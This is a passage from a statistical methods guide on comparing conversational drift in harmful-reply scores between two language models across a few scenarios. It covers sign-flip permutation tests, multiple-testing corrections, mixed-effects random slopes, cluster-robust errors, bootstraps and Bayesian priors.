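Changing the judge lowers the difference by 0.2, and changing the simulated user lowers it by 0.6. The first figure is fairly precise because both judges scored the same transcripts, so random variation between reruns cancels out. The second is less precise because it compares different conversations. It is based on four averages, one for each pairing of model and simulated user, and each average comes from 12 conversations. Its standard error is therefore √(4 × 0.625/12), or 0.46, even if we draw conclusions only about these four scenarios, so the drop of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Repeating all eight scenarios would reduce the standard error to 0.32.

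Such a subset can therefore detect a large dependence on the simulated user but cannot rule out a moderate one. Two simulated users are also too few to estimate how much simulated users vary in general. It makes more sense to treat them as fixed, report all four numbers and limit the claim to the combinations tested. If model A had scored clearly worse in all four, the result would be less likely to depend on one judge or one simulated user.

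### Running the conditions at the same time

Model versions are the hardest of these factors to control, because a company can change a model without changing its name, and results from one API endpoint have reversed within two months. If the team runs all of model A's conversations in the first week and all of model B's in the second, and the provider of the simulated user or the judge changes that model in between, the effect will look like a difference between A and B.

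Interleaving the conditions prevents this. For each scenario, the team can run A and B on the same day in random order, and spread the three reruns over three different days. A change in the simulated user then affects both models about equally. A change in model A will still affect only A, but it may show up as a gap between A's earlier and later reruns. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) similarly runs the methods it compares on the same day and uses a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

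Scoring can wait until all the conversations are complete. The judge should then see them in shuffled order, without the models' names. The team should record the date and exact model version for every call and keep the transcripts, so that it can rescore them if the judge changes or becomes unavailable. It can also use models with downloadable weights for the judge and the simulated user, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, to avoid unannounced updates.

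## One number per conversation, paired comparisons and permutation tests

The simplest sound way to compare models A and B reduces the judge's scores for all 960 replies to eight differences, one per scenario. The analyst first summarises each conversation as one number, then averages each model's three reruns of each scenario, and finally subtracts model B's average from model A's within each scenario. This makes the sample size eight, which is correct for a claim about scenarios like these because the scenario is the unit of replication.

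### Choosing the number and what it leaves out

The right number to use for each conversation depends on the question. An average score measures how harmful the conversation was overall, and a slope measures how quickly the replies got worse. If one bad reply is enough to matter, the number can be 1 if any reply scores 7 or more and 0 otherwise. Averaging this number over three reruns gives a failure rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

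Estimating a slope reliably takes a reasonable number of turns. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of rats balancing on a rotating rod on three successive days, where one slip can greatly change a rat's slope. With the turn variance of 2.5 from the running example, a slope fitted to five turns has a standard error of 0.5 points per turn, compared with 0.06 for 20 turns.

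The team should choose the number before seeing the scores. If it tries all three and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, it is more likely to report a difference that arose by chance.

Reducing 960 rows to eight loses little when every conversation has the same length and every scenario has the same number of reruns. The average of the conversation averages then equals the average of all the replies.

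In *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, McNabb and Murayama (2021) simulated data with 12 clusters of ten observations each. A t-test on the 12 cluster averages and a mixed-effects model, which analyses every observation at once, both gave t = 2.68 and p = 0.023.

Reducing each conversation to a slope loses a little more statistical power. Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues (2012), in *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data*, simulated two groups of ten subjects with 20 strongly autocorrelated measurements each. Comparing the subjects' slopes gave false positives 4.3% of the time. When the groups differed, it detected the difference in 38% of simulations, compared with 46% for a mixed-effects model that described the autocorrelation correctly. A mixed-effects model that wrongly assumed independent errors gave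 false positives 33% of the time.

The losses are larger when conversations differ in length. A slope from a conversation that ended after five turns counts as much as one from a full conversation, although it is far noisier. *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data* (Bloom, Thieu and Bolger, 2022) also points out that this kind of analysis cannot properly estimate how much an effect varies between clusters. The eight differences vary partly because scenarios differ and partly because three reruns are noisy, and the differences alone do not show how much is due to each. McNabb and Murayama add that the method cannot handle crossed random factors, as in a study meant to generalise to new scenarios and new judges at once.

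### Comparing the models within each scenario

Suppose the team chooses the slope, expressed as the rise in score per ten turns. After averaging the reruns, it has these figures:

| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
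| 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| **Mean** | **1.0** | **0.675** | **0.325** |

The slopes vary a lot between scenarios, but a scenario with a steep slope for one model tends to have a steep slope for the other, so subtracting one slope from the other within each scenario removes the shared variation. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.13. An analyst who compared the two columns as separate groups would get 0.44 and see no sign of a difference between the models.

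### The sign-flip test

The p-value can come from a permutation test, which compares the observed result with the results from every relabelling that would be equally likely if there were no effect. The idea goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) retells his 1935 example of a colleague who claimed to know whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher imagined preparing eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70.

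For paired differences, the relabelling consists of swapping the two models' names within a scenario. If the models behaved identically, it would be pure chance that scenario 1 gave a difference of 0.9 and not −0.9. The test works as follows:

1. Write down the eight differences and their mean, 0.325.
2. List every way of giving each difference a plus or a minus sign. With eight differences there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns, including the observed one.
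3. Calculate the mean for each pattern.
4. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as 0.325, in either direction.
5. Divide the count by 256.

The count can be checked by hand. With all eight signs positive, the mean is 0.4. Making only the 0.1 negative gives 0.375, and making either one of the two 0.2s negative gives 0.35. Three patterns give exactly 0.325. In one, only the 0.3 is negative, and in the other two, the 0.1 and one of the 0.2s are negative. The observed data is one of those two. That makes seven patterns with means of 0.325 or above, and reversing every sign gives seven more with means of −0.325 or below. The p-value is therefore 14/256, or 0.055.

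The number of patterns doubles with each extra scenario. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, notes that Fisher ran this test on Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, which have 32,768 patterns. Twenty scenarios have about a million patterns, which a computer can easily list. With more scenarios than that, analysts usually draw patterns at random. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests ways of giving language models feedback on code, lists every pattern for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 for 36 tasks.

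When a permutation test uses random draws, the analyst has to count the observed pattern as one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this by adding one to both the number of draws at least as extreme as the observed result and the total number of draws. Otherwise the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of random draws can justify.

### Why a t-test gives a different answer

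A paired t-test on the same eight differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, 0.325/0.128 = 2.54, and the p-value is the probability of a value at least that far from zero if the true mean difference were zero.

Much of the gap between 0.04 and 0.055 comes from rounding. The differences have only one decimal place, so six of the 14 patterns, including the observed one and its mirror image, tie exactly with the observed result, and the test counts every tie as "at least as extreme". With more decimal places, the other four ties would break, and the p-value would fall between 10/256 (0.039) and 14/256 (0.055). Software can miss exact ties because of tiny arithmetic errors, so the comparison should allow a small tolerance. For the differences in average score given earlier, which ranged from −1.2 to 3.3, the tests nearly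 agree. The sign-flip test gives 0.16 and the t-test about 0.15.

The t-test and the sign-flip test both assume that the scenarios are independent. According to Hemerik, the t-test also requires the differences to be normally distributed with the same variance, while the sign-flip test requires only that they be symmetric around their mean. This makes the sign-flip test safer when conversations vary much more in some scenarios than in others.

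Symmetry is guaranteed if the models behave identically, because swapping their names then changes nothing, but not if they differ from scenario to scenario and are only equally harmful on average. Suppose model A scores 0.1 lower than model B in 90% of scenarios and 0.9 higher in the other 10%. The average difference is zero. But a random set of eight scenarios has a 43% chance of including none where model A scores higher, in which case all eight differences are −0.1 and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.008 in favour of model A. A t-test would also wrongly favour model A. Real scores are noisier than this, but these studies are meant to find rare, severe failures like those in the example. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) shows that the error from skewed values disappears as the sample grows, but this helps little with only eight scenarios.

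The team should decide beforehand which test to report. With these data, neither p-value justifies a confident conclusion, and switching to the t-test because its result is below 0.05 would be a mistake.

### A confidence interval from the same test

The sign-flip test can also show which true differences are compatible with the data. To check whether the true difference could be 0.5, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from all eight differences and repeats the test. The p-value is 0.25, so 0.5 is compatible. Subtracting 0.7 instead gives a p-value of 0.03, so 0.7 is not compatible.

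The 95% confidence interval contains every value that the test does not reject at the 5% level, a method called inverting the test. Here the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.63, with zero just inside it. The t-test's interval is almost the same, from 0.02 to 0.63. Both intervals are more informative than the p-values because they show that model A's scores might rise at nearly the same rate as model B's or by over half a point more every ten turns.

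### The smallest possible p-value

The number of scenarios limits how small a sign-flip test's p-value can be. The result is most extreme when all the differences have the same sign. Reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so at least two sign patterns always count towards the p-value. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest possible p-value as 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of paired differences.

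| Scenarios | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

With five scenarios, a two-sided test at the 5% level cannot detect a difference, however large it is and however many times the team reruns each scenario. With six, it can detect one only if one model does better than the other in all six. With the 16 scripts that Au Yeung and colleagues wrote, the p-value could be as low as 0.00003.

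Scenarios in which the models tie do not affect the p-value, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. Ties are often found when the number per conversation is whether any failure occurred. If five of the eight scenarios produce no failure from either model, only three nonzero differences can remain, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

A t-test has no such limit and can give p = 0.001 with four scenarios, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and four differences are too few to confirm that. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements in models, treats the sign-flip test's conservatism in tiny samples as an advantage. It accepts an improvement only if the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05 and a separate confidence interval excludes zero. When few relabellings exist, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona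 Subspace* fixes in advance how large an effect must be to matter and uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence.

### Which labels an analyst may shuffle

A permutation test is valid only if the units it shuffles are exchangeable, meaning that if there were no effect, rearranging them would not change the probabilities of the possible results. For grouped data, *Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes between shuffling whole blocks and shuffling observations within a block. The right choice depends on how the researchers produced the data.

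In the running example, the analyst may swap the names of models A and B within a scenario. Each conversation's 20 turns stay together in their original order, so the test requires no assumptions about how the turns depend on one another.

The analyst may also shuffle the model names among the six conversations in each scenario, three from each model. If the models behave identically on a scenario, all 20 ways of dividing its conversations into two groups of three are equally likely. Eight scenarios give 20⁸ arrangements, about 26 billion, so the smallest possible p-value is no longer a concern. But this test treats reruns as the unit, so it supports a claim only about these eight scenarios.

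Shuffling the model names among all 960 replies is not valid, because it breaks up the conversations and brings back pseudoreplication.

Shuffling the turns within a conversation to test for a trend is also invalid. It may seem reasonable to compare the slope of the real conversation with the slopes of shuffled versions. But autocorrelation lets scores wander up or down for long stretches without any lasting trend. Shuffling removes it, so the shuffled slopes are too close to zero. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5, such a test would find a trend in more than 20% of 20-turn conversations that have none. (Biswas and Lin also shuffled turns, but they did so to measure how much the order mattered, not to test for a trend.)

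*Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (Romano and Tirlea, 2024) offers a partial remedy, dividing the slope by a standard error that allows for dependence between neighbouring turns. The guarantee holds only as the series becomes long, and 20 turns is short. It is easier to calculate one slope per conversation and leave the turns in order. Serial dependence makes each slope noisier, and the variation in slopes between scenarios includes that noise.

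### Testing whether drift differs between models

Papers that compare several chatbots often test each one separately and report which of them got worse. In the running example, a sign-flip test on model A's eight slopes gives p = 0.023, and the same test on model B's gives p = 0.086. These separate tests do not show that only model A deteriorates over a long conversation.

The data do not support that. Model B's scores also rose, by 0.675 points per ten turns, and a p-value of 0.086 is not evidence that the true rise is zero. The claim is about the difference between the models, so the team has to test that difference. The right-hand column of the table shows this test, which gives a p-value of 0.055.

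Gelman and Stern made the general point in a 2006 article. In an earlier blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman illustrated it with two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate has a p-value of 0.012, and the second equals its standard error. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

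The problem also affects results well away from the 0.05 threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, and 0.2, which most would dismiss. The two estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

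Researchers still often make the mistake of testing two groups separately and treating differing p-values as evidence that an effect differs between them. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers with titles claiming that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had made this mistake. Only 48 papers directly compared the sexes and found a difference that supported the title. Another 18 reported a comparison that contradicted it.

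Testing each model's slope separately can also miss a real difference when the comparison is paired. Gelman's formula for the standard error of a difference applies to independent experiments, but models A and B share their scenarios. The standard error of their difference is therefore 0.13, while the standard error of each model's average slope is about 0.31. Both models could have non-significant slopes and still differ clearly.

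Slopes from live conversations also mix drift with the effect of harder prompts at later turns. To compare drift alone, the team can use the fixed test message described earlier. For each model and scenario, it subtracts the message's average score without any history from its average score after the conversation. It then subtracts model B's result from model A's in each scenario and applies the sign-flip test to the eight resulting differences.

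### Many models and many behaviours

Kirgis and colleagues scored each reply for eight behaviours. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Five models make ten pairs, so comparing every pair on every behaviour takes 80 tests.

The best-known correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It works poorly with few scenarios because it also multiplies the smallest possible p-value. With eight scenarios, that minimum is 0.0078, so testing eight behaviours raises it to 8 × 0.0078 = 0.0625. No behaviour could reach the 5% level, even if model A did worse on it in every scenario.

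The maximum-statistic method, or maxT, avoids this by building the correction into the permutation test. Hemerik describes it as by far the most popular resampling method for limiting the chance of any false positive. In the running example it would work like this:

1. For each behaviour, calculate the eight scenario differences and their mean.
2. Choose a sign pattern and apply it to every behaviour at once, so that swapping the models in scenario 3 swaps all eight of their scores there.
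3. Record the largest mean, ignoring its sign, among the eight behaviours.
4. Repeat this for all 256 patterns.
5. For each behaviour, the corrected p-value is the share of patterns whose largest mean is at least as big as the mean observed for that behaviour.

Suppose model A is more flattering than model B in all eight scenarios, by 1.2 points on average, and the absolute differences for each of the other seven behaviours average at most 0.9. No pattern of signs can then give any of those seven a mean further from zero than 0.9, and only two of the 256 patterns give flattery a mean as far from zero as 1.2. The corrected p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008, the same as if the team had tested flattery alone.

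After finding a difference in one behaviour, the analyst can remove that behaviour and repeat the procedure with the rest, which sometimes reveals more differences. If the behaviours have different scales, the analyst should compare t-statistics instead of means, because otherwise the behaviour with the widest scale would usually determine the maximum.

The maxT method gains most over Bonferroni when the behaviours are correlated, as flattery and agreement with delusions may well be. Bonferroni allows for the worst case, in which each test adds its own separate chance of a false positive. MaxT flips all the behaviours together, which preserves their correlations, so it does not overcorrect when the eight measures largely overlap. In one of Hemerik's examples, with data on five cars and ten tests at a 10% error rate, Bonferroni could not have found anything and maxT found two associations.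 In a larger dataset, maxT found 74 and Holm's method, an improved version of Bonferroni, found 53.

The same approach works for several models. With five models, each scenario has ten pairwise differences, and the analyst flips the signs of all ten together and records the largest mean difference. This assumes that the ten differences, taken together, are symmetric around zero when there is no effect. Shuffling all five names within each scenario avoids that assumption but tests only whether all five models are alike. If one model is much worse than the rest, the shuffles spread its extreme scores among the others and can obscure a real difference between two of the others.

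Drawing more random patterns does not remove the limit that eight scenarios impose, although it can help in larger studies. For each of the 113 tests described earlier, Schessl resampled the conversations 2,000 times and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.001, but reporting a single finding would have required a p-value below 0.0004, so the analysis could report either no findings or at least three. Increasing the resamples to 19,999 removed that restriction and raised the number of findings from 30 to 31.

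## Mixed-effects models and bootstraps with few conversations

A mixed-effects model analyses all 960 scores at once, which keeps information that is lost when they are reduced to eight scenario differences. It estimates how much the scores vary between scenarios, between reruns and from turn to turn. A claim about scenarios in general still depends on only eight scenarios, and leaving the wrong term out of the model can hide this.

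### The model, term by term

Let M be ½ for model A and −½ for model B. Let T be the number of turns from the middle of the conversation, counted in tens, so that it runs from −0.95 at turn 1 to 0.95 at turn 20. The model for each score is then

score = (b₀ + b₁M + b₂T + b₃MT) + (s₀ + s₁M + s₂T + s₃MT) + (c₀ + c₁T) + e

The b terms are averages over all scenarios, which statisticians call fixed effects. The figures given earlier supply their values:

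| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average level of the two models | 4.2 |
| b₁ | Model A's average minus model B's | 0.8 |
| b₂ | Average rise per ten turns (the drift slope) | 0.84 |
| b₃ | Model A's rise per ten turns minus model B's | 0.325 |

As with the simpler slopes, b₂ and b₃ measure drift alone only if the design holds the prompts constant.

The s terms describe how each scenario departs from those averages. One scenario may draw worse replies from both models (s₀) or show a wider gap between them (s₁). Its scores may also rise faster for both models (s₂), or for one model more than the other (s₃). The c terms do the same for each conversation, since reruns differ in level (c₀) and slope (c₁). There is no c term for M because each conversation uses only one model.

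The remaining error, e, is specific to a single turn. To allow for serial correlation, the analyst can model each turn's error as r times the previous turn's error plus independent noise, where r is the lag-1 correlation.

The s and c terms are random effects. The software treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates their spread. Terms that shift all of a unit's scores, such as s₀ and c₀, are random intercepts. Terms that change the effect of the model or the turn, such as s₃ and c₁, are random slopes. The four scenario terms have four standard deviations and six correlations, so the software must estimate ten quantities from eight scenarios.

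In the R package lme4, the formula is `score ~ model * turn + (1 + model * turn | scenario) + (1 + turn | conversation)`. The conversation column needs 48 different labels. If it contains only "rerun 1", "rerun 2" and "rerun 3", lme4 will fit the model as if there were only three conversations. lme4 cannot fit serially correlated errors, but nlme and glmmTMB can.

### Why the random slope matters most

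Suppose that model A's scores rise no faster than model B's on average, but the difference in slope varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5 per ten turns. Eight scenarios may by chance include more positive differences than negative ones. A mixed-effects model with s₃ allows for this, but one with only random intercepts treats all the variation in slopes as noise between turns.

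With the turn variance of 2.5 from earlier, the intercepts-only model gives b₃ a standard error of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.25. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 16%. With 40-turn conversations the rate would be about 50%, because extra turns reduce the noise in each slope but not the differences between scenarios.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in simulated experiments where 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items under two conditions. Models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% to 50% of the time. Models that also let the effect of the condition vary between people and between items gave them about 6% of the time.

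A follow-up by Barr (2013), *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, covers the case closest to drift, in which two groups may change differently over time. With 24 units and no random slope, the false-positive rate was 17% with 4 observations per condition, 27% with 8, and 40% with 16. In a three-factor design, the rate was 24% when the model left out only the slope for the effect under test, 20% when it left out every slope, and 6% when it included only the slope for the effect under test.

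Barr's rule is to take the factors in the effect under test, find those that vary within the unit, and include a random slope for their combination. In the running example, each scenario has both models and all 20 turns, while each conversation has one model and 20 turns. That gives these requirements:

| Claim | Scenario term needed | Conversation term needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores higher on average (b₁) | s₁ | c₀ |
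| Scores rise during conversations (b₂) | s₂ | c₁ |
| Model A's scores rise faster (b₃) | s₃ | c₁ |

Leaving out s₀ is a smaller mistake. It mainly makes the test less sensitive, because s₀ shifts both models' scores equally and cannot create a difference between them. If the claim covers only these eight scenarios, the analyst can treat all the scenario terms as fixed but still needs the conversation terms.

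Ignoring serial correlation can also produce false positives, as it did in simulations by Vossoughi and colleagues. Including c₁ removes much of that problem, because a conversation whose errors drift upwards looks like one with a steeper slope.

Models with only random intercepts are common. Aquilina and colleagues used one for their main analysis in *Lost in Delusion*. Barr and colleagues looked at 20 articles that used mixed-effects models in one psycholinguistics journal. Six used only random intercepts without justifying the choice, and another six did not describe their random effects.

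### How many random slopes to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the fullest structure the design allows, which they call maximal. In the running example, that is the whole equation above. They argue that the design should determine the structure, because experiments are built to detect average effects and often have too little data to detect variation in those effects, so an analyst who keeps only the statistically significant slopes will drop some that are real, especially in a small study. They also found that the maximal model was more powerful than Clark's older min F′ test. With 12 items, the maximal model detected a real effect in 46% of simulations, compared with 33% for min F′.

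Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, objected that the maximal model can greatly reduce power. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people responded to 20 items and the true effect did not vary. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time and the intercepts-only model 46%. The maximal model's false-positive rate was only 3%, below the intended rate. They recommend starting with the full model and removing terms that the data do not support, using a lenient 20% threshold.

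The two papers disagree partly because their simulations covered different situations. In the simulations by Barr and colleagues, the variance of the slopes was on average as large as the residual variance. Matuschek and colleagues deliberately studied slopes that were hard to detect, with a variance of at most 16% of the residual variance. Leaving out the slope risks too many false positives when effects vary a lot between scenarios, but including it reduces power when they hardly vary.

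With eight scenarios, the data often won't show which situation applies. In the earlier case, where slope differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a likelihood-ratio test at the 20% level would keep s₃ only about half the time. This test compares the model's fit with and without s₃. The rest of the time, the analyst would use a standard error that is too small, and the overall false-positive rate would be roughly 9%. For a planned test of drift in a study this small, it makes sense to keep the slope that the claim depends on, whatever the data suggest, and to simplify the rest of the model.

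### Degrees of freedom in small samples

A mixed-effects model can still give a p-value that is too small if the software treats the study as large. In the running example, b₃ is 2.54 standard errors from zero. A normal distribution gives p = 0.011, while a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios, gives p = 0.04. The t distribution is more appropriate because the standard error comes from the variation among eight scenarios, even though the data have 960 rows.

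The right number of degrees of freedom is less obvious when the data are unbalanced, so lme4 prints no p-values. Satterthwaite's method estimates how uncertain the standard error is and sets the degrees of freedom of the t distribution to match. The Kenward–Roger method also enlarges the standard error, because the variances are themselves estimates. The R package lmerTest provides both methods (Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen, *Tests in Linear Mixed Effects Models*).

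Both methods keep false positives close to 5% in simulations with as few as 12 people and 12 items, provided the analyst fits the model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the default in lme4. Using the normal distribution instead gives false positive rates of up to 8% in the same conditions. Adding items does not make up for having few people.

### Failed fits and variances of zero

Software sometimes fails to find a stable solution, or finds one at a boundary, with a variance of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. lme4 reports a boundary solution as a singular fit.

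In the running example, the software would estimate the variance of s₃ as zero. The eight slope differences have a variance of 0.13, which is less than the 0.25 expected from noise between turns alone, given a turn variance of 2.5, so there is no variation left for s₃ to explain. This does not show that the scenarios are alike, because even if the true standard deviation of s₃ were 0.5, about 16% of studies this size would give an estimate of zero.

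In this example, the boundary fit also raises the standard error of b₃ from 0.13 in the paired t-test to 0.18, and the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.07. The mixed-effects model is probably the better guide here, because it uses the turn-level data, which show that the eight differences are closer together than expected. But Satterthwaite's method may now report hundreds of degrees of freedom, because the fitted model contains no differences in slope between scenarios. In another dataset, that increase in degrees of freedom could make a weak result look strong.

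Nonzero estimates are also imprecise. With eight scenarios, the 95% interval for a between-scenario standard deviation runs from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate, even without any noise from reruns. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore compatible with anything from about 0.33 to 1.0. Eight scenarios are too few to support conclusions based on the size of such an estimate.

When a fit fails, Barr and colleagues suggest first removing the correlations between random effects, which did little harm in their simulations. The team should decide the order of removal before seeing the results. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, decided in advance to remove slopes for its less central effects first, beginning with an interaction. A team studying differences in drift could not copy that order, because it most needs the interaction slope, s₃.

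### Ordered and yes-or-no scores

A harm score from 0 to 10 is ordinal, meaning 7 is worse than 6, but the step between them may not equal the step from 0 to 1. The equation above treats all steps as equal. A cumulative logit model avoids this assumption by estimating ten cut-points between the eleven scores, and how much each term changes the odds of a score above any cut-point. If the outcome is whether a reply was harmful, the analyst can use a logistic model, which has one cut-point.

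Random slopes matter just as much in these models. A guide from the tidyverse, a collection of R packages, compares three language models by running each one three times on 25 questions and grading the answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. Its formula, `score ~ LLM + (1 | id)`, lets questions differ in difficulty but assumes that the gaps between the models are the same on every question. That assumption may be adequate for a claim about these 25 questions, but a claim about other questions also needs a random slope for the language model.

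Small studies cause two further problems with yes-or-no scores. If model B never produces a harmful reply, the estimated difference between the models becomes infinite. Also, lmerTest's corrections apply only to linear models, so the p-values from a logistic model with eight scenarios rely on large-sample approximations. A test on the per-scenario failure rates is worth reporting as well.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

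Analysts can also fit an ordinary regression without random effects and correct its standard errors afterwards. For each scenario, a cluster-robust calculation adds up the errors of all the replies, weighted by how strongly each affects the estimate, and squares the total. If the errors within a scenario tend to point in the same direction, they don't cancel and the standard error is larger. The analyst does not need to specify how the turns depend on one another.

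The method estimates the standard error from one total per cluster, so with eight scenarios it has only eight totals. The regression also partly fits the noise, which makes the standard errors too small on average. In a balanced study, a simple correction fixes this and gives the same standard error as the paired t-test, 0.13. The correction works less well when some clusters are much larger than others or when only a few clusters receive one of the conditions. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 clusters as the standard minimum.

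*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes better corrections. CV3, which recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, has usually been the most reliable in simulations, although it can be too cautious. The R package clubSandwich includes a version of it. Analysts still need to compare the result with a t distribution based on the number of clusters.

According to the guide, clustering at too fine a level produces a serious excess of false positives, which gets worse as clusters grow. Clustering by conversation carries this risk when 48 conversations come from only eight scenarios. It still supports a claim about these eight scenarios if the regression includes a separate term for each pairing of scenario and model, plus a separate slope for each pairing if the claim concerns drift.

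Even if the regression gives each conversation its own intercept, the standard errors still need to be clustered by conversation. The intercepts remove differences in average level, but a predictor's effect can still vary between conversations, which is the same problem as a missing random slope.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap avoids relying on a t distribution by creating many artificial datasets in which the effect is absent. To test b₃, the analyst would:

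1. Fit the regression with b₃ set to zero and save the error for each reply.
2. Choose a random sign for each scenario and multiply all of that scenario's errors by it.
3. Add the new errors to the fitted scores, refit the full regression and calculate the t-statistic for b₃.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the t-statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the balanced running example, this reproduces the sign-flip test and its p-value of 0.055. It is more useful when conversations differ in length or the regression includes other variables.

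It also has the same limit, because eight scenarios allow only 255 sign patterns besides the original, as *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) points out. With fewer than about 12 clusters, the paper recommends choosing from six multipliers instead of two. With six, eight scenarios allow about 1.7 million combinations and much finer p-values, but the evidence still comes from only eight scenarios.

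### Resampling scenarios and conversations

In the running example, a cluster bootstrap would draw eight scenarios at random with replacement, so each new dataset would repeat some and leave out others. The analyst would calculate b₃ in each dataset, and the middle 95% of the results would form a percentile interval.

With few clusters, the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow. With eight clusters, the standard deviation of the resampled means is only √(7/8) of what it should be, and the percentiles correspond to roughly 1.96 standard errors, while the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom requires 2.36. The percentile interval for a mean is therefore only about 77% as wide as the t interval. With normally distributed data, it would contain the true value about 89% of the time instead of 95%.

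The percentile interval for b₃ runs from about 0.09 to 0.56 and appears to clearly exclude zero. But the t interval runs from 0.02 to 0.63, and the sign-flip interval just includes zero. Drawing more bootstrap samples does not help, because the problem is the small number of scenarios.

Resampling whole clusters works well when there are enough of them. In simulations modelled on the study's 202 real conversations, Schessl resampled whole conversations and found false-positive rates of 4.7% to 6.3%. The study had just four users, so Schessl used resampling by user only as a sensitivity check.

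Software can make the problem easy to miss. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that compares language models with a single command. With up to 12 items, the library runs the sign-flip test exactly but reports a bootstrap interval next to the p-value. A team that entered its eight scenario averages for each model could therefore get a p-value above 0.05 and an interval that excludes zero.

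A hierarchical bootstrap can count the same noise twice, even though it seems to follow the structure of the data more closely than a single-level one. It resamples scenarios, then conversations within each scenario, and sometimes turns as well. The differences between scenario averages already include the variation between conversations within a scenario, so resampling those conversations adds that variation again.

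Resampling reruns as well as scenarios would widen the interval for b₃, where noise within scenarios is large, to about −0.04 to 0.69. The interval for the difference in average score, where scenarios differ more, would still be only about 87% as wide as the t interval. One error widens the interval and the other narrows it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. For a claim about scenarios in general, it is better to resample whole scenarios with their contents unchanged, and to use a t interval when there are few scenarios.

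### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model can use the same equation, but the analyst also specifies a prior for each unknown. A prior is a probability distribution describing how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the data. The model combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which the analyst can use to calculate the probability that b₃ is above zero.

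Priors are most useful for the quantities that eight scenarios measure badly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of slopes across scenarios is very unlikely to be as high as 5 points per ten turns. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 reflects this by putting 95% of its probability below 2. It also deals with the boundary problem, because the model averages over all plausible values of the standard deviation instead of estimating it as zero.

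*Modeling Clustered Data with Few Clusters* (McNeish, 2015) compared methods from several disciplines and found that Bayesian estimation was among the clearly better ones. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used Bayesian hierarchical regressions to evaluate AI tutors because each participant played a learner with each system several times.

With so few scenarios, the prior can also change the conclusion, so the team should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. With the half-normal prior above and a flat prior on b₃, the probability that model A's scores rise faster is about 94%. Reducing the half-normal's scale from 1 to 0.2 raises it only to 96%. But a sceptic who expects most models to drift at similar rates might give b₃ a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability then falls to 87%, and the estimate of b₃ halves from 0.325 to about 0.16. The team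 should report the results under both priors on b₃, because the data are too weak to settle the disagreement.

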